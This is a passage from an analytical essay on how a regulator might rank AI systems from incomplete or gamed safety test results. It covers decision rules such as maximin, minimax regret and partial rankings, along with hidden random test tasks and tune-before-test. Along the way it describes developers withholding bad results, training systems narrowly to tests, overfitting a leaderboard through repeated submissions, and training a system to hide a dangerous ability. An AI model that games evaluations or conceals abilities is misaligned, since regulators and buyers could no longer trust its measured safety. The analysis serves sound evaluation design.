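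Dominitz and Manski show how wide the range can get with an American election poll from May 2024. Donald Trump had the support of 54.4% of respondents, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. His true support could therefore have been anything from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters report something close to the 54.4% because they assume that non-respondents resemble respondents with the same characteristics. Dominitz and Manski call strong conclusions built on such assumptions "incredible certitude". A regulator who averages only C's reported results makes the same kind of assumption about hazard 3.

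As a compromise, they suggest limiting how far the regulator assumes the missing results differ from the reported ones. If the regulator had grounds to believe that C's rate on hazard 3 is at most five percentage points above its reported average of 2.5%, the ceiling would be 7.5%. C's average could then be no higher than 4.17%, barely above A's. The regulator would need evidence for this limit, such as later audits of systems that had left the same result blank.

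The regulator could also ask experts. Savage suggested that a group whose members disagree about the probabilities but have to act together should pick the option that minimises the largest regret any member expects. If one expert is sure that C's missing rate is 0% and another is sure that it is 20%, the maximum regrets are those in the table. Savage called this rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion counts the same whether one person holds it or a hundred do. He also warned that members might lie about their beliefs to influence the result. An expert with ties to A's developer would have a reason to give a high ceiling for C's missing rate.

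A rough ceiling is sometimes enough to rank the systems. Maximin gives the order A, B, C for any ceiling above 10%, and regret gives the same order for any ceiling above 17%.

### How regret can reward withholding

The two rules start to disagree when the ceiling falls below 17%. With a ceiling of 12%, for example, C's average can be no higher than 5.67%, so its maximum regret falls to 1.67 points, while A's stays at 2.33 and B's at 3.33. C now ranks first under regret, having overtaken A when the ceiling dropped below 14%. Maximin still ranks A first, because its worst case is 4%, compared with 5% for B and 5.67% for C.

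Suppose C's developer has run the missing test and found a failure rate of 11%. If it reports this, C's average is 5.33% and C comes last under either rule. If it withholds the result and the regulator minimises regret with a ceiling of 12%, C comes first. The regulator compares A with the best possible case for C, so the missing result counts against A as well as C.

A's developer can also withhold a result to regain first place. If it withholds A's 10% on hazard 3, and each blank could be anything from 0 to 12%, the maximum regrets become 3 points for A, 4.33 for B and 5 for C. With a ceiling of 20%, B would come first instead, so a high ceiling discourages withholding. But the regulator would then be setting the ceiling for its effect on developers, not because it thinks 20% is realistic.

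Gaming also causes trouble for a regret rule, because a reported result may not reflect the true rate. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) surveys a similar problem in experiments on public policy, where the effect an experiment measures may differ from the effect the policy would have. If the possible difference is small compared with the sampling error, the minimax-regret choice follows the data. As the possible difference grows, the choice relies on the data less and eventually ignores them. Likewise, a regulator who thought developers could change their scores a lot would have little reason to use the tests.

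Neither rule makes up for the coverage gap. Hazard 4 has no test, so the regulator would have to give all three systems the same range for it. That raises every system's worst case by the same amount, and likewise every system's maximum regret, so neither ranking changes. Neither rule can account for a hazard that nobody has thought of, because it isn't among the possible states.

### Maximin and the values in between

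Critics object that maximin depends only on the worst case. Suppose a fourth system, D, has a full set of results and an average failure rate of 8.3%. Maximin ranks D just above C, whose worst case is 8.33%, yet C is safer if its missing failure rate is below 19.9%. When only these two are compared, D's maximum regret is about 6.6 percentage points and C's is 0.03.

Defenders can appeal to a theorem that Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1951 and later refined with Kenneth Arrow. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version. Suppose a decision-maker has consistent preferences, prefers options that are better in every state, and doesn't care how the states are labeled or whether two states with identical outcomes count as one state or two. Its choice can then depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes.

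To see why, suppose one option turns out badly in two states and well in a third, while another turns out badly in one and well in the other two. Someone who doesn't care how finely the states are divided, or what they are called, must rank these options equally, since each has a bad possibility and a good one. An option that turns out badly in one state, well in another and somewhere in between in the third must then rank equally with them.

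In the same argument, the second option is at least as good as the first in every state and better in one, so most people would prefer it. However, the 2020 post notes that adding this preference to the four conditions produces a contradiction. A regulator who thinks rates of 1% to 10% are more plausible than rates near 20% has some information about probabilities, and would do better to use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a suitable set.

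### Regret and the added option

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which Herman Chernoff pointed out and Savage discusses, in that adding an option can change the order of the existing options. Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher also has geese and therefore switches to duck.

When the regulator ranks systems by maximum regret, a new entrant can change the order of the others. With a ceiling of 12%, C ranks first, followed by A and B. Now a new system, E, enters with failure rates of 4% and 5% on the first two hazards and no reported rate for the third. E does worse than C on both hazards with reported results, and its maximum regret of 5.33 points puts it last. But E's average could be as low as 3%, which raises C's maximum regret from 1.67 to 2.67 points. A's stays at 2.33, so A now ranks first. A's developer could cause this by entering a poor system of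 its own.

Savage accepted that no rule with this property can claim to pick the best option. He defended minimax regret only as a rule of thumb, and in his preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. A regulator could try to solve the problem by measuring every system against one fixed failure rate, whatever else is on the market. Each system's shortfall is then its harm minus a constant, so the ranking becomes the maximin ranking.

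Maximin avoids this problem because a system's worst case doesn't depend on its competitors. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to leaderboards where people vote between two models' answers, though these votes are evidence about user preferences, not safety. Their method assigns probabilities to models to make the lowest win rate across different groups of users as high as possible. When they divided the votes by the language of the prompt, their method spread the probability over four models, while a method that pooled all the votes chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also prove that adding variants of a model that do no better than the original against any opponent leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged. This theorem wouldn't cover E, which might turn out to be safer than C on hazard 3. The method also produces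 a set of winners instead of a ranking.

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules of this kind by the conditions they satisfy. One condition, explained in TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), is that a bonus or penalty that applies to every option in one state shouldn't affect the choice. Regret satisfies this condition, but maximin doesn't. In the example with the original three systems and the 20% ceiling, suppose that, if C's missing rate is 0%, an unrelated harm equal to 10 points will occur whichever system the regulator picks. A's worst case rises to 14 and C's to 11.67, so C now comes first under maximin, although the regulator can do nothing about the extra harm. The regrets don't change, so the ranking by regret stays the same.

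### Mixing the best and worst cases

Hurwicz's own rule softens maximin by giving some weight to the best case. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) writes it as a weighted average of an option's highest and lowest utility. For harm, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the best case, the regulator minimises

α × (lowest possible harm) + (1 − α) × (highest possible harm).

When α is 0, this rule is the same as maximin. With a ceiling of 20%, C's score is 8.33 − 6.67α, so C overtakes B when α is above 0.5 and A when α is above 0.65. The rule still ignores everything between the extremes and, like maximin, fails the condition about bonuses and penalties.

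A regulator more worried about a bad result on one hazard could combine the average score with the score on the worst hazard. If it gives the worst hazard a weight of λ and the average a weight of 1 − λ, A scores 4 + 6λ and B scores 5. B ranks first once λ is above one sixth, so even a modest weight on the worst hazard reverses the order.

Nobody has a principled way to set α, but the choice affects developers' incentives to report. Hurwicz's rule scores C's blank as a rate of 20 × (1 − α)%. At α = 0.5 that is 10%, so a developer that has measured a rate of 15% improves its score by leaving the result out.

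## Third view: rank two systems only when reasonable weightings agree

To rank every pair of systems, a regulator has to choose values it can't fully defend, such as a weight for each hazard or Hurwicz's α. A more cautious regulator can decide which values are reasonable and rank one system above another only if it ranks higher under all of them. This leaves every other pair unranked, so the result is a partial ranking.

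### The rule and the three systems

Let W be the set of weightings that the regulator considers admissible, and Π the set of probability distributions it can't rule out for the missing results. If rᵢ is the list of system i's failure rates, then i ranks above j when

w · E_P[rᵢ] ≤ w · E_P[rⱼ] for every w in W and every P in Π,

and the inequality is strict at least once.

Suppose the regulator thinks each of the three tested hazards should get between 20% and 40% of the weight. A's score is w₁ + w₂ + 10w₃, which equals 1 + 9w₃ because the weights sum to 1, and B's score is always 5. Lower scores are better, so A ranks above B whenever w₃ is below 4/9. Within the regulator's limits, A's score stays between 2.8 and 4.6, so A ranks above B under every weighting the regulator allows.

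C is unranked against both. If its missing rate is 0%, it beats A and B under every admissible weighting, and if the rate is 20%, it loses to both under every admissible weighting. The missing result alone causes this, so the regulator couldn't place C even if it knew the right weights. If C's developer published the result, the order would be:

| C's failure rate on hazard 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|
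| below 4% | C, A, B |
| 4% to 8% | A and C above B, but unranked against each other |
| 8% to 8.5% | A, C, B |
| 8.5% to 15% | A above B and C, which are unranked against each other |
| above 15% | A, B, C |

A narrower range for the missing rate would also help. With the 7.5% ceiling from the previous section, C would rank above B. But if hazard 4 had more than about 2% of the weight, its unknown rates would leave even A and B unranked.

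In the second and fourth rows, the regulator has all the results but still can't rank one pair, because it hasn't decided how much each hazard matters. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this "indecisiveness in tastes" and distinguishes it from "indecisiveness in beliefs". More testing can resolve only indecisiveness in beliefs.

### Bewley and the status quo

Bewley (1986) dropped the completeness condition of expected-utility theory in *Knightian Decision Theory*, so that someone with a set of probability distributions prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution. To explain what people do when they can't compare two options, he assumed inertia, meaning that they keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative.

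Unranked systems may not be equally safe, since C is unranked against both A and B even though A ranks above B. A public body that treated unranked systems as interchangeable might replace A with C, and later C with B, and end up with a system that does worse than A under every admissible weighting. Bewley's inertia rule prevents this because the body would never replace A with C.

The drawback is that a body's choice then depends on which system it already uses. A body that uses C will keep it, and one that uses A will reject a newcomer that may be much safer but is missing one test result.

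### How often weightings agree

*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) applied Bewley's idea to weights. It studied indices such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which then gave equal weight to a country's health, education and standard of living.

Foster and colleagues' agreement rule is closely related to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule. A regulator using maximin would compare A's worst score with B's, even if the two scores came from different weightings. Foster and colleagues instead take the difference between the scores under each weighting and then find its worst value, so both systems are scored with the same weights. The rules can therefore disagree. If any weighting is admissible and two systems have the same failure rate on their worst hazard, maximin ranks them equally, even if one is safer on everything else. The agreement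 rule ranks the safer one first.

The difference is linear in the weights, so the regulator only has to check the corners of the admissible set. In the example, the corners are the three weightings that give two hazards 40% each and the third 20%.

Foster and colleagues also measure how robust each comparison is. Let a be the leader's advantage at the starting weights, and b the other system's largest advantage under any weights at all. Robustness is then

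r = a/(a + b),

or 1 if no weighting reverses the order. With equal starting weights, A leads B by one point, while B leads by five if hazard 3 gets all the weight, so r is 1/6. A therefore stays ahead if at least five-sixths of the weight is spread equally, wherever the rest goes.

In the 2004 figures for 177 countries, 69.7% of pairs kept their order under all possible weights. Among the top ten countries, only four of 45 pairs did. The size of a lead was also a poor guide to its robustness. Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada by the same 0.006 points, but Australia's lead held under all weights, while Ireland's had a robustness of only 14.3%.

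AI safety tests would probably agree less often than this. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, link the share of robust comparisons to the correlation between an index's components. Countries with higher incomes tend to have better health and education, whereas the correlations between safety benchmarks are often near zero, even when the benchmarks share a label. If results on different hazards were independent, the chance that one of two systems was safer on all n hazards would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 25% for three hazards and about 0.05% for AILuminate's twelve. A regulator assessing many hazards would therefore have to rule out some weightings to rank many systems.

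*Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) suggests basing the limits on a consensus about the lowest and highest acceptable weight for each component. *Weighting and comparison robustness with composite indicators* (Seth, Foster and McGillivray, 2021) adds that the limits can differ between components, or can specify only which components should count for more. Regulators could agree that help with nerve agents should never count for less than abusive language, without agreeing on exact weights.

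Supporters of a single score can object that these limits are as arbitrary as weights. If the upper limit in the example rises from 40% to 45%, A no longer ranks above B. But widening the limits can only remove rankings, not reverse them. With a single score, raising hazard 3's weight from 44% to 45% moves B ahead of A. Two regulators who use the agreement rule can't publish opposite orders for the same pair if there is at least one weighting they both accept.

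### Generalized stochastic dominance

A weighted average also assumes that every extra percentage point of failures on a hazard does the same harm, which is doubtful for hazards such as help with nerve agents. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, offer a method that can avoid this assumption, but only for criteria where the order of the scores is meaningful and the size of the differences isn't. They developed it for classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) and tried it on ordinary classification tasks, not safety tests.

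This method scores each classifier on several criteria for each of several data sets. One classifier's scores on a data set are better than another classifier's if they are at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the criteria have meaningful units, one improvement is worth at least as much as another when it is at least as large on every criterion, so equal improvements are worth the same anywhere on the scale. The method also assumes that scores from different data sets are comparable and that the data sets are a random sample of those that matter. One classifier dominates another if its average utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits these comparisons.

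A computer can check this with a linear program, which finds the lowest value of a sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the utilities of all the combinations of scores that occurred, from 0 for the worst possible combination to 1 for the best. The program finds the utilities least favourable to the first classifier. If the first classifier's average utility is still at least as high as the second's, the first dominates. The number of constraints can grow with the fourth power of the number of score combinations, so large comparisons take a lot of computation.

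One classifier may dominate another in a small sample by chance. To test for this, Jansen and colleagues pool the two classifiers' results, randomly divide them into two groups many times, and repeat the calculation for each division. The original result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds at least 95% of the values from the random divisions.

The method has a parameter, δ, for the smallest difference in utility that the decision-maker cares about. Raising it excludes utility functions under which some improvement is worth almost nothing. That leaves fewer functions to disagree, so a higher δ can add ranked pairs but never remove them. Jansen and colleagues compared eight classifiers, or 28 pairs, on 16 data sets:

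| Method | Ranked pairs out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the size of differences | 2 |
| Using the size of differences, δ = 0 | about 21 |
| δ = 0.004 | 23 |
| δ = 0.0077, the highest value possible | 26 |

Most of the gain came from using the size of the differences, so a regulator unwilling to assume that every extra point means the same harm would probably have to leave many more pairs unranked. Raising δ only to rank more pairs would add an assumption about values, not evidence. A tiny δ is easier to justify because it makes the statistical test more sensitive. Setting it to 0.00001 left the order in the sample unchanged but raised the number of significant results from one to 15, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

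A later version, in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024), replaces the ranking with a set of leading classifiers, made up of every classifier that no other strictly dominates. On 80 data sets, with accuracy and two measures of computing time as criteria, this left three of seven classifiers. A cruder rule, which drops a classifier only if a rival beats it on every data set, left all seven. The paper also calculates how many data sets could be unrepresentative before a finding fails. In one case, that number was seven of the 80. A regulator that suspected gaming could do the same calculation for its own tests, though it would probably have fewer than 80.

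### When test settings disagree

Agreement across weightings isn't enough if the results depend on how the evaluator runs the test. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open-weight models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Yi families, on five alignment-related benchmarks. It varied the wording of the instructions, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the model's output and the scoring method, which gave 48 combinations of settings for four of the benchmarks and 12 for the fifth.

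For each pair of models, they count the settings in which the first scores higher (N₊) and those in which the second does (N₋). Out of N settings in total, the flip rate is

min(N₊, N₋)/N.

The ranking of the pair is free of strict reversals exactly when the flip rate is zero. This is the agreement rule again, with settings in place of weights. Every benchmark had at least one pair that failed it:

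| Benchmark | Subject | Highest flip rate for any pair | Orders reached, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | repeating common falsehoods | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 25.0% | 3 |

An evaluator could therefore rank the three models in any order on XSTest by choosing the settings. Only one of the six possible orders required the most random output setting.

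The evidence is narrow. The models date from 2024, Li and colleagues compressed them to run on consumer hardware, and none of the benchmarks tests resistance to jailbreaks. XSTest measures excessive caution, which isn't what most people mean by danger. The flip rate also counts a tiny lead the same as a large one, so some reversals may be between practically equal models. A regulator could ignore leads smaller than the sampling error.

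It could also prescribe the settings. On TruthfulQA, all 12 combinations gave the same order when the scorer compared the probabilities that a model assigned to fixed answers. When the scorer graded the model's written answers instead, the highest flip rate was 36.1%. Prescribing the first method would produce a stable ranking, but it might be the wrong ranking because customers read written answers.

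### Can buyers use a partial ranking?

A buyer has to choose a system, so a regulator that won't rank A against C seems to offer little help. Judging by the Human Development Index, unranked pairs will probably be most common among the leading systems, where buyers most want guidance.

One reply is that buyers often know more about their own priorities than the regulator does. The regulator can publish the condition under which an order holds, for example that A is safer than B unless hazard 3 gets more than 4/9 of the weight. A company whose product doesn't involve hazard 3 can choose A over B. The regulator can also publish the range of places each system could take, for example that A is first or second, B is second or third, and C could be anywhere. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid the least safe system can choose A, because it is never last.

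A list of the systems that no other system beats under every admissible weighting can include some that nobody should choose. Suppose there are two hazards and any weighting is admissible. System X has failure rates of 0% and 10%, Y has 10% and 0%, and Z has 6% on both. Neither X nor Y beats Z under every weighting, so Z stays on the list. But under any given weighting, at least one of X and Y has a weighted failure rate of 5% or less, which is better than Z's 6%. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, contrasts pairwise rules with a stricter rule called E-admissibility. In this setting, E-admissibility keeps only systems that come first under at least one admissible weighting, so it removes Z.

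Such lists may also be easier to game. Allouah and Duchi (2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*) attacked four benchmarks that measure capability, not safety. They submitted thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two language models, then used the published feedback to build a final entry. When the leaderboard revealed only results that no earlier entry dominated, the final entry came first on the test but not on fresh questions in an average of 95% of trials. This happened in 49% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records for a single overall score. An entry can be undominated in many more ways than it can set an overall record, so the attacker learns more about the hidden questions. However, the attack used up to 32,768 submissions per trial, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

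### Hiding among the unranked

A more serious objection is that a developer can escape a low rank by withholding a bad result, so only developers with good results have a reason to publish them. B ranks below A, but if B's developer withholds its result for hazard 3, the regulator has to allow for any rate from 0 to 20% and can no longer rank B against A. C's developer gains from publishing its missing result if the rate is below 8%, but does better to withhold it if the rate is above 8.5%.

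Simple tiers make this worse. If the regulator's top tier contains every system that no other system beats, A and C are in it and B is below them. C is in a higher tier than B because C is missing a result, even though B's developer reported everything.

The regulator can avoid this by ranking only the systems with full results, labelling the rest "not established" and naming the missing test. A then ranks above B, and C has no rank until its developer reports. If B's developer withholds a result, B is also labelled "not established" instead of tying with A. A pair that is unranked only because reasonable weightings disagree should get a different label, since neither developer has left anything out.

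These labels can guide decisions without a full ranking. A public body can limit its purchases to the ranked group, and an inspector can start with the systems marked "not established". In the example, the regulator also knows that C's result on hazard 3 is the most useful thing to ask for next.

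## Fourth view: change how tests are given so that gaming does not pay

The first three views are different ways to turn a table of failure rates into a ranking. People who hold the fourth view think the regulator should first worry about how the numbers got into the table.

Suppose A's two rates of 1% are genuine. A's average over the three tested hazards is 4%, so A is safer than B, whose average is 5%. Now suppose A's developer spent months training A for those two tests, and that in ordinary use A fails 6% of the time on each of those hazards. A's true average is then 7.3%, so B is safer. The regulator sees 1%, 1% and 10% in both cases. A formula gives the same ranking whenever it gets the same table, so no formula that ranks A against B can be right in both.

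The regulator could mark down scores it distrusts, but it would need to know by how much. For capability benchmarks the right amount may be small, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found only slightly higher capability estimates on the benchmarks that developers optimise for. The regulator could instead change the test so that narrow preparation no longer gives an advantage. Two proposals from 2026 do this, one by hiding which tasks the regulator will use and the other by giving every system the same preparation. The evidence for both comes from capability benchmarks.

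### What a fixed public test leaves out

Truong and colleagues describe a game between an evaluator, here the regulator, and one developer. A finite set of tasks matters to the public, and each task has a weight μ that measures how much it matters, for example by how often people run into it. The weights sum to 1. A task can be a single prompt or a whole benchmark. Each side knows about only some of the tasks, and there may be some that neither knows about.

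The regulator first announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score. The developer builds its system knowing these rules, and the regulator then runs the test and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest score, while the regulator wants the system with the best average performance over every task that matters, including the ones it can't test.

If the regulator announces a fixed list, the developer builds whatever scores best on that list. Truong and colleagues prove that when the list is incomplete, there is always some possible set of missing tasks that makes this the wrong system to build. In the proof, they take any system that falls short of the top score and suppose there is one missing task on which it does best and which matters enough to outweigh everything else. The public would then be better off with that system, but the developer has no reason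 to build it.

The theorem is about what could happen, and a fixed list would still work tolerably if systems that do well on hazards 1 to 3 usually do well on hazard 4 too. The regulator can't rely on this, because results on different safety benchmarks are often only weakly related.

### One task drawn at random

Their remedy is for the regulator to keep its list of tasks secret, draw one at random after the developer has committed to a system, and score the system on it. The developer then has to act on its belief π about how likely each task is to come up. It maximizes its expected score by building the system with the best average performance weighted by π.

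Truong and colleagues prove that the public's loss, compared with the best system the developer could have built, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π).

B is the largest difference that the choice of system can make to the score on any one task. TV is the total variation distance between μ and π, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 0 if the developer's belief matches what matters to the public and 1 if the two don't overlap. The bound holds because when π and μ are close, a system's average scores under them are also close, so the best system under one can't be very bad under the other.

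In the running example, suppose the four hazards matter equally, so each has a weight of 25%. A developer that is sure hazard 4 won't come up, and thinks the other three equally likely, has a TV of 0.25. The bound is then B, which is no help because the loss could never be larger than that. If the developer thinks hazard 4 has a 10% chance and the others 30% each, TV falls to 0.15 and the bound to 0.6B. With failure rates between 0 and 20%, that allows a loss of up to 12 percentage points. (A slightly more careful version of the proof replaces the 4 with a 2, which would make it 6.)

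The actual effect can be much better than the bound. In a simplified model like the one Truong and colleagues use in their simulation, the squares of the developer's skill levels on the four hazards can add up to at most 1. If the developer ignores hazard 4, its average skill is 0.433, compared with a best possible 0.5. If it believes hazard 4 has a 10% chance of being tested, the average rises to about 0.472, which recovers more than half of the loss.

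The regulator still has no test for hazard 4. The developer prepares for that hazard only because it thinks the regulator might have one, so the regulator must not reveal that no test exists. This also works only if developers know about the hazard. Hiding the list doesn't help with a danger that neither side has noticed, unless work on other hazards happens to reduce it.

### Leaks and repairs

A score from one random task is very noisy. The regulator can average over k tasks instead, which cuts the variance from σ² to about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of a system's scores across tasks. But if the regulator tests repeatedly and the developer sees the tasks each time, the developer gradually learns what is on the list and notices that hazard 4 never comes up.

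Truong and colleagues model the developer's belief as a mixture of its initial belief and its observations. If the regulator uses k tasks per round from a total of N, observations make up kt/(kt + N) of the mixture after t rounds. With 400 tasks in total, that share after 50 rounds is 20% if the regulator uses two tasks per round and 80% if it uses 32. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts out knowing every task and how much each one matters, which makes the starting point about as favourable as it could be.

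The regulator can respond by correcting its list. In the model, the regulator finds one gap per round, is more likely to find large gaps than small ones, and moves a share ρ of its testing towards tasks near the gap. It might learn of gaps from incident reports, from reviewing which languages or hazards it has neglected, or from checking whether the ranking changes when it uses different tasks. What the developer learned earlier goes out of date, so the share it knows settles at k/(ρN + k) instead of climbing towards 100%.

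To choose k, Truong and colleagues add the variance to this share and minimise

σ²/k + k/(ρN + k).

If ρN is greater than σ², the minimum is at

k* = σρN/(√(ρN) − σ).

With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the regulator should use about two tasks. If it corrects its list ten times more slowly, it should use only one.

A regulator ranking systems should be wary of that answer. The average of two tasks has a standard error of 0.3/√2, about 21 percentage points, while A and B never differ by more than five points on any hazard. Giving every system the same two tasks would cancel some of the noise, but probably not enough. The formula weights variance and leakage equally, but a regulator need not. If the regulator weights variance a hundred times as heavily, k* rises to about 36 and the standard error falls to five points.

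The correction rate may be the hardest number to improve in practice. HELM, a well-known public evaluation project at Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

Tasks can also leak when nobody publishes them. To test a closed system, an evaluator normally sends prompts through the developer's interface, and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that the developer receives them in plain text. Contracts and no-logging agreements help, but the prompts could still end up in later training by accident. One solution is secure hardware that hides the prompts from the developer and the model from the evaluator. The software nonprofit OpenMined piloted such a system in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using five rows of test data and GPT-2, a model from 2019.

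### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated developer. They used 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge and reasoning, to estimate how much each question depends on each of eight underlying skills. They then built a pool of 400 tasks and gave the regulator 90 that drew on only four of the skills.

The developer neglected the other four skills no matter how many of the 90 tasks the regulator published. When the regulator instead used one random task, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks of its own came close to the best possible result. Developers that knew about fewer skills did worse.

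Over repeated rounds, the loss grew steadily if the regulator never corrected its list, and it grew faster when the regulator revealed more tasks. If the regulator did correct the list, the loss rose and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, as many benchmarks do today.

The formula for k* was only a rough guide. For a correction rate of 0.01 it gave about 10 tasks per round, but 3 worked best in the simulation. For a rate of 0.1 it gave about 12, while 34 worked best and a wide range did nearly as well. These runs assumed a standard deviation of 1.4, which is impossible for pass rates between 0 and 1, so a regulator shouldn't use these numbers.

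The simulation uses real task data but represents the developer with a formula, which always follows the theory's assumptions and leaves out the difficulty of training a model. It therefore shows that the mathematics works on realistic tasks, but not how OpenAI or Alibaba would respond to a hidden safety test.

### The race to overtake

The developer in this game has no rivals and cares only about its expected score, whereas developers in a ranking care about beating each other. A developer that only wants first place might respond to a random draw of tasks by specialising in one and hoping it is drawn.

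*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies this competition. Each developer has a model with a fixed underlying quality, known to the other developers but not to the evaluator. Each chooses how much effort to put into preparing for the benchmark. A higher rank brings a larger reward, and a developer's payoff is its reward minus the cost of its effort.

They assume that the better of two models scores higher if both developers make the same effort, and that extra effort helps less and less until the score levels off. They also assume that the extra effort a weaker model needs to match a better one never shrinks as the target score rises.

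If nobody prepares, the models rank in order of quality. The developer at rank r could then prepare just enough to overtake the model above it. Call that effort eᵣ, its cost c(eᵣ) and the reward for rank r Rᵣ. Nobody has a reason to start preparing if, for every rank below the first,

c(eᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ.

The ranking is stable and correct when overtaking a higher-ranked developer costs at least as much as the difference in reward between the two ranks.

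If the condition fails for even one pair of neighbours, there is no stable outcome in which each developer settles on a definite level of effort. Chen and colleagues show that any such outcome would have to rank the models by quality. The developer in last place would then gain nothing from preparing, so it would stop. The next developer up would no longer need to defend its place, so it would stop too, and so on to the top. The only remaining candidate is an outcome in which nobody prepares, and that isn't stable if a developer can overtake another with little effort.

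With two developers, the weaker one prepares a little and moves into first place. The stronger one responds by preparing a little more. This goes on until the weaker one finds it too expensive and gives up, at which point the stronger one can relax, and the race starts again. A score published during the race depends partly on when the regulator happened to look. (One introductory sentence in the paper blames flat rewards for this, but in the theorem it is a *large* gap between neighbouring ranks that causes the trouble.)

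A regulator or other public body can often control what a high rank is worth. Chen and colleagues set this option aside because someone who runs a leaderboard has no such control. If a public body gives its whole contract to the top system, or inspects only those ranked below tenth, it creates a large gap in value between two neighboring ranks. It could instead split the contract or make inspections gradually more frequent further down the ranking.

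### Tune-before-test

Chen and colleagues analyse a solution called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every system the same training on the test's task before scoring it. Developers can still prepare, but extra training now achieves little, so overtaking another system takes more effort. Chen and colleagues prove that the effort required never falls as the evaluator adds training. Once there is enough training to make the "nobody prepares" outcome stable, adding more doesn't make it unstable.

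To see how large the effect might be, they trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a benchmark of questions about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its quality and fitted a curve to each model's progress. According to these curves, if the evaluator did no training, a developer could change the ranking with 18 extra training steps of eight examples each. If the evaluator first trained every model for 3,000 steps, the developer would need at least 384,668 extra steps.

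The second figure depends heavily on how the fitted curves flatten out, and the models all come from one family, so competing developers' systems might behave differently. Much less training might also be enough. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that about four steps of training would deter the hardest pair to stabilise, assuming that moving up one place is worth 1,000 steps of effort. Their formula leaves out a constant factor, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

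The evaluator needs suitable training data and a way to train each system. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version that needs no separate training data, and this version brought model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much closer together. But a regulator still needs the developer's cooperation, or a legal power to demand it, to train a closed system.

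### Does safety have a single underlying quality?

The theorem guarantees a ranking by underlying quality. Chen and colleagues justify the idea of an underlying quality with evidence that one general factor explains much of language models' performance on capability benchmarks. The evidence for a similar factor in safety is weaker.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three looks more like a trade-off than a quality, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. For AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks and declined to infer any common safety factor.

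Individual benchmarks differ in whether a single factor dominates their results. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that one factor dominated the results of MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, but *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found no single dominant factor in HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues note that their model also works if quality has several parts, as long as each benchmark combines them with its own fixed weights. The theorem then still holds, but only for one test at a time. The regulator would get a stable ranking for each hazard and would still have to decide how to combine the rankings, which is the problem the first three views address.

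### Would the training change what the test measures?

It is reasonable for a capability test to measure how well a system could do with some practice, but for most safety tests the regulator wants to know what the system does as sold. Suppose the regulator trains A, B and C to refuse requests related to hazard 3, and all three then fail 1% of the time. This shows that all three can learn to refuse, but customers will still get the version of A that fails 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, which is that the method may make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts during the test.

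I think tune-before-test suits two other kinds of safety test better. The first checks whether a system has a dangerous ability, such as knowing how to make a nerve agent. A developer gains from a *low* score on such a test and might train the system to hide the ability, but some training by the regulator could bring it back out. The second measures how easily someone could train the safeguards out of an open model, so the regulator wants to study training itself. The theorem doesn't directly cover either kind, because it assumes that developers work to raise a score that measures quality.

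### When it is better to announce the test

Hidden tests may not deter developers who think the risk of being caught is small. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Lazear (2006) compared school exams to police patrols. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they may slow down everywhere, or they may decide the risk is too small to matter and speed everywhere.

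The same reasoning applies to a regulator that can test only one of ten hazards. Suppose the developer loses 100 if it fails the test. If the regulator picks the hazard in secret, each hazard has a 10% chance of being tested, so the developer's expected loss from not preparing for it is 10.

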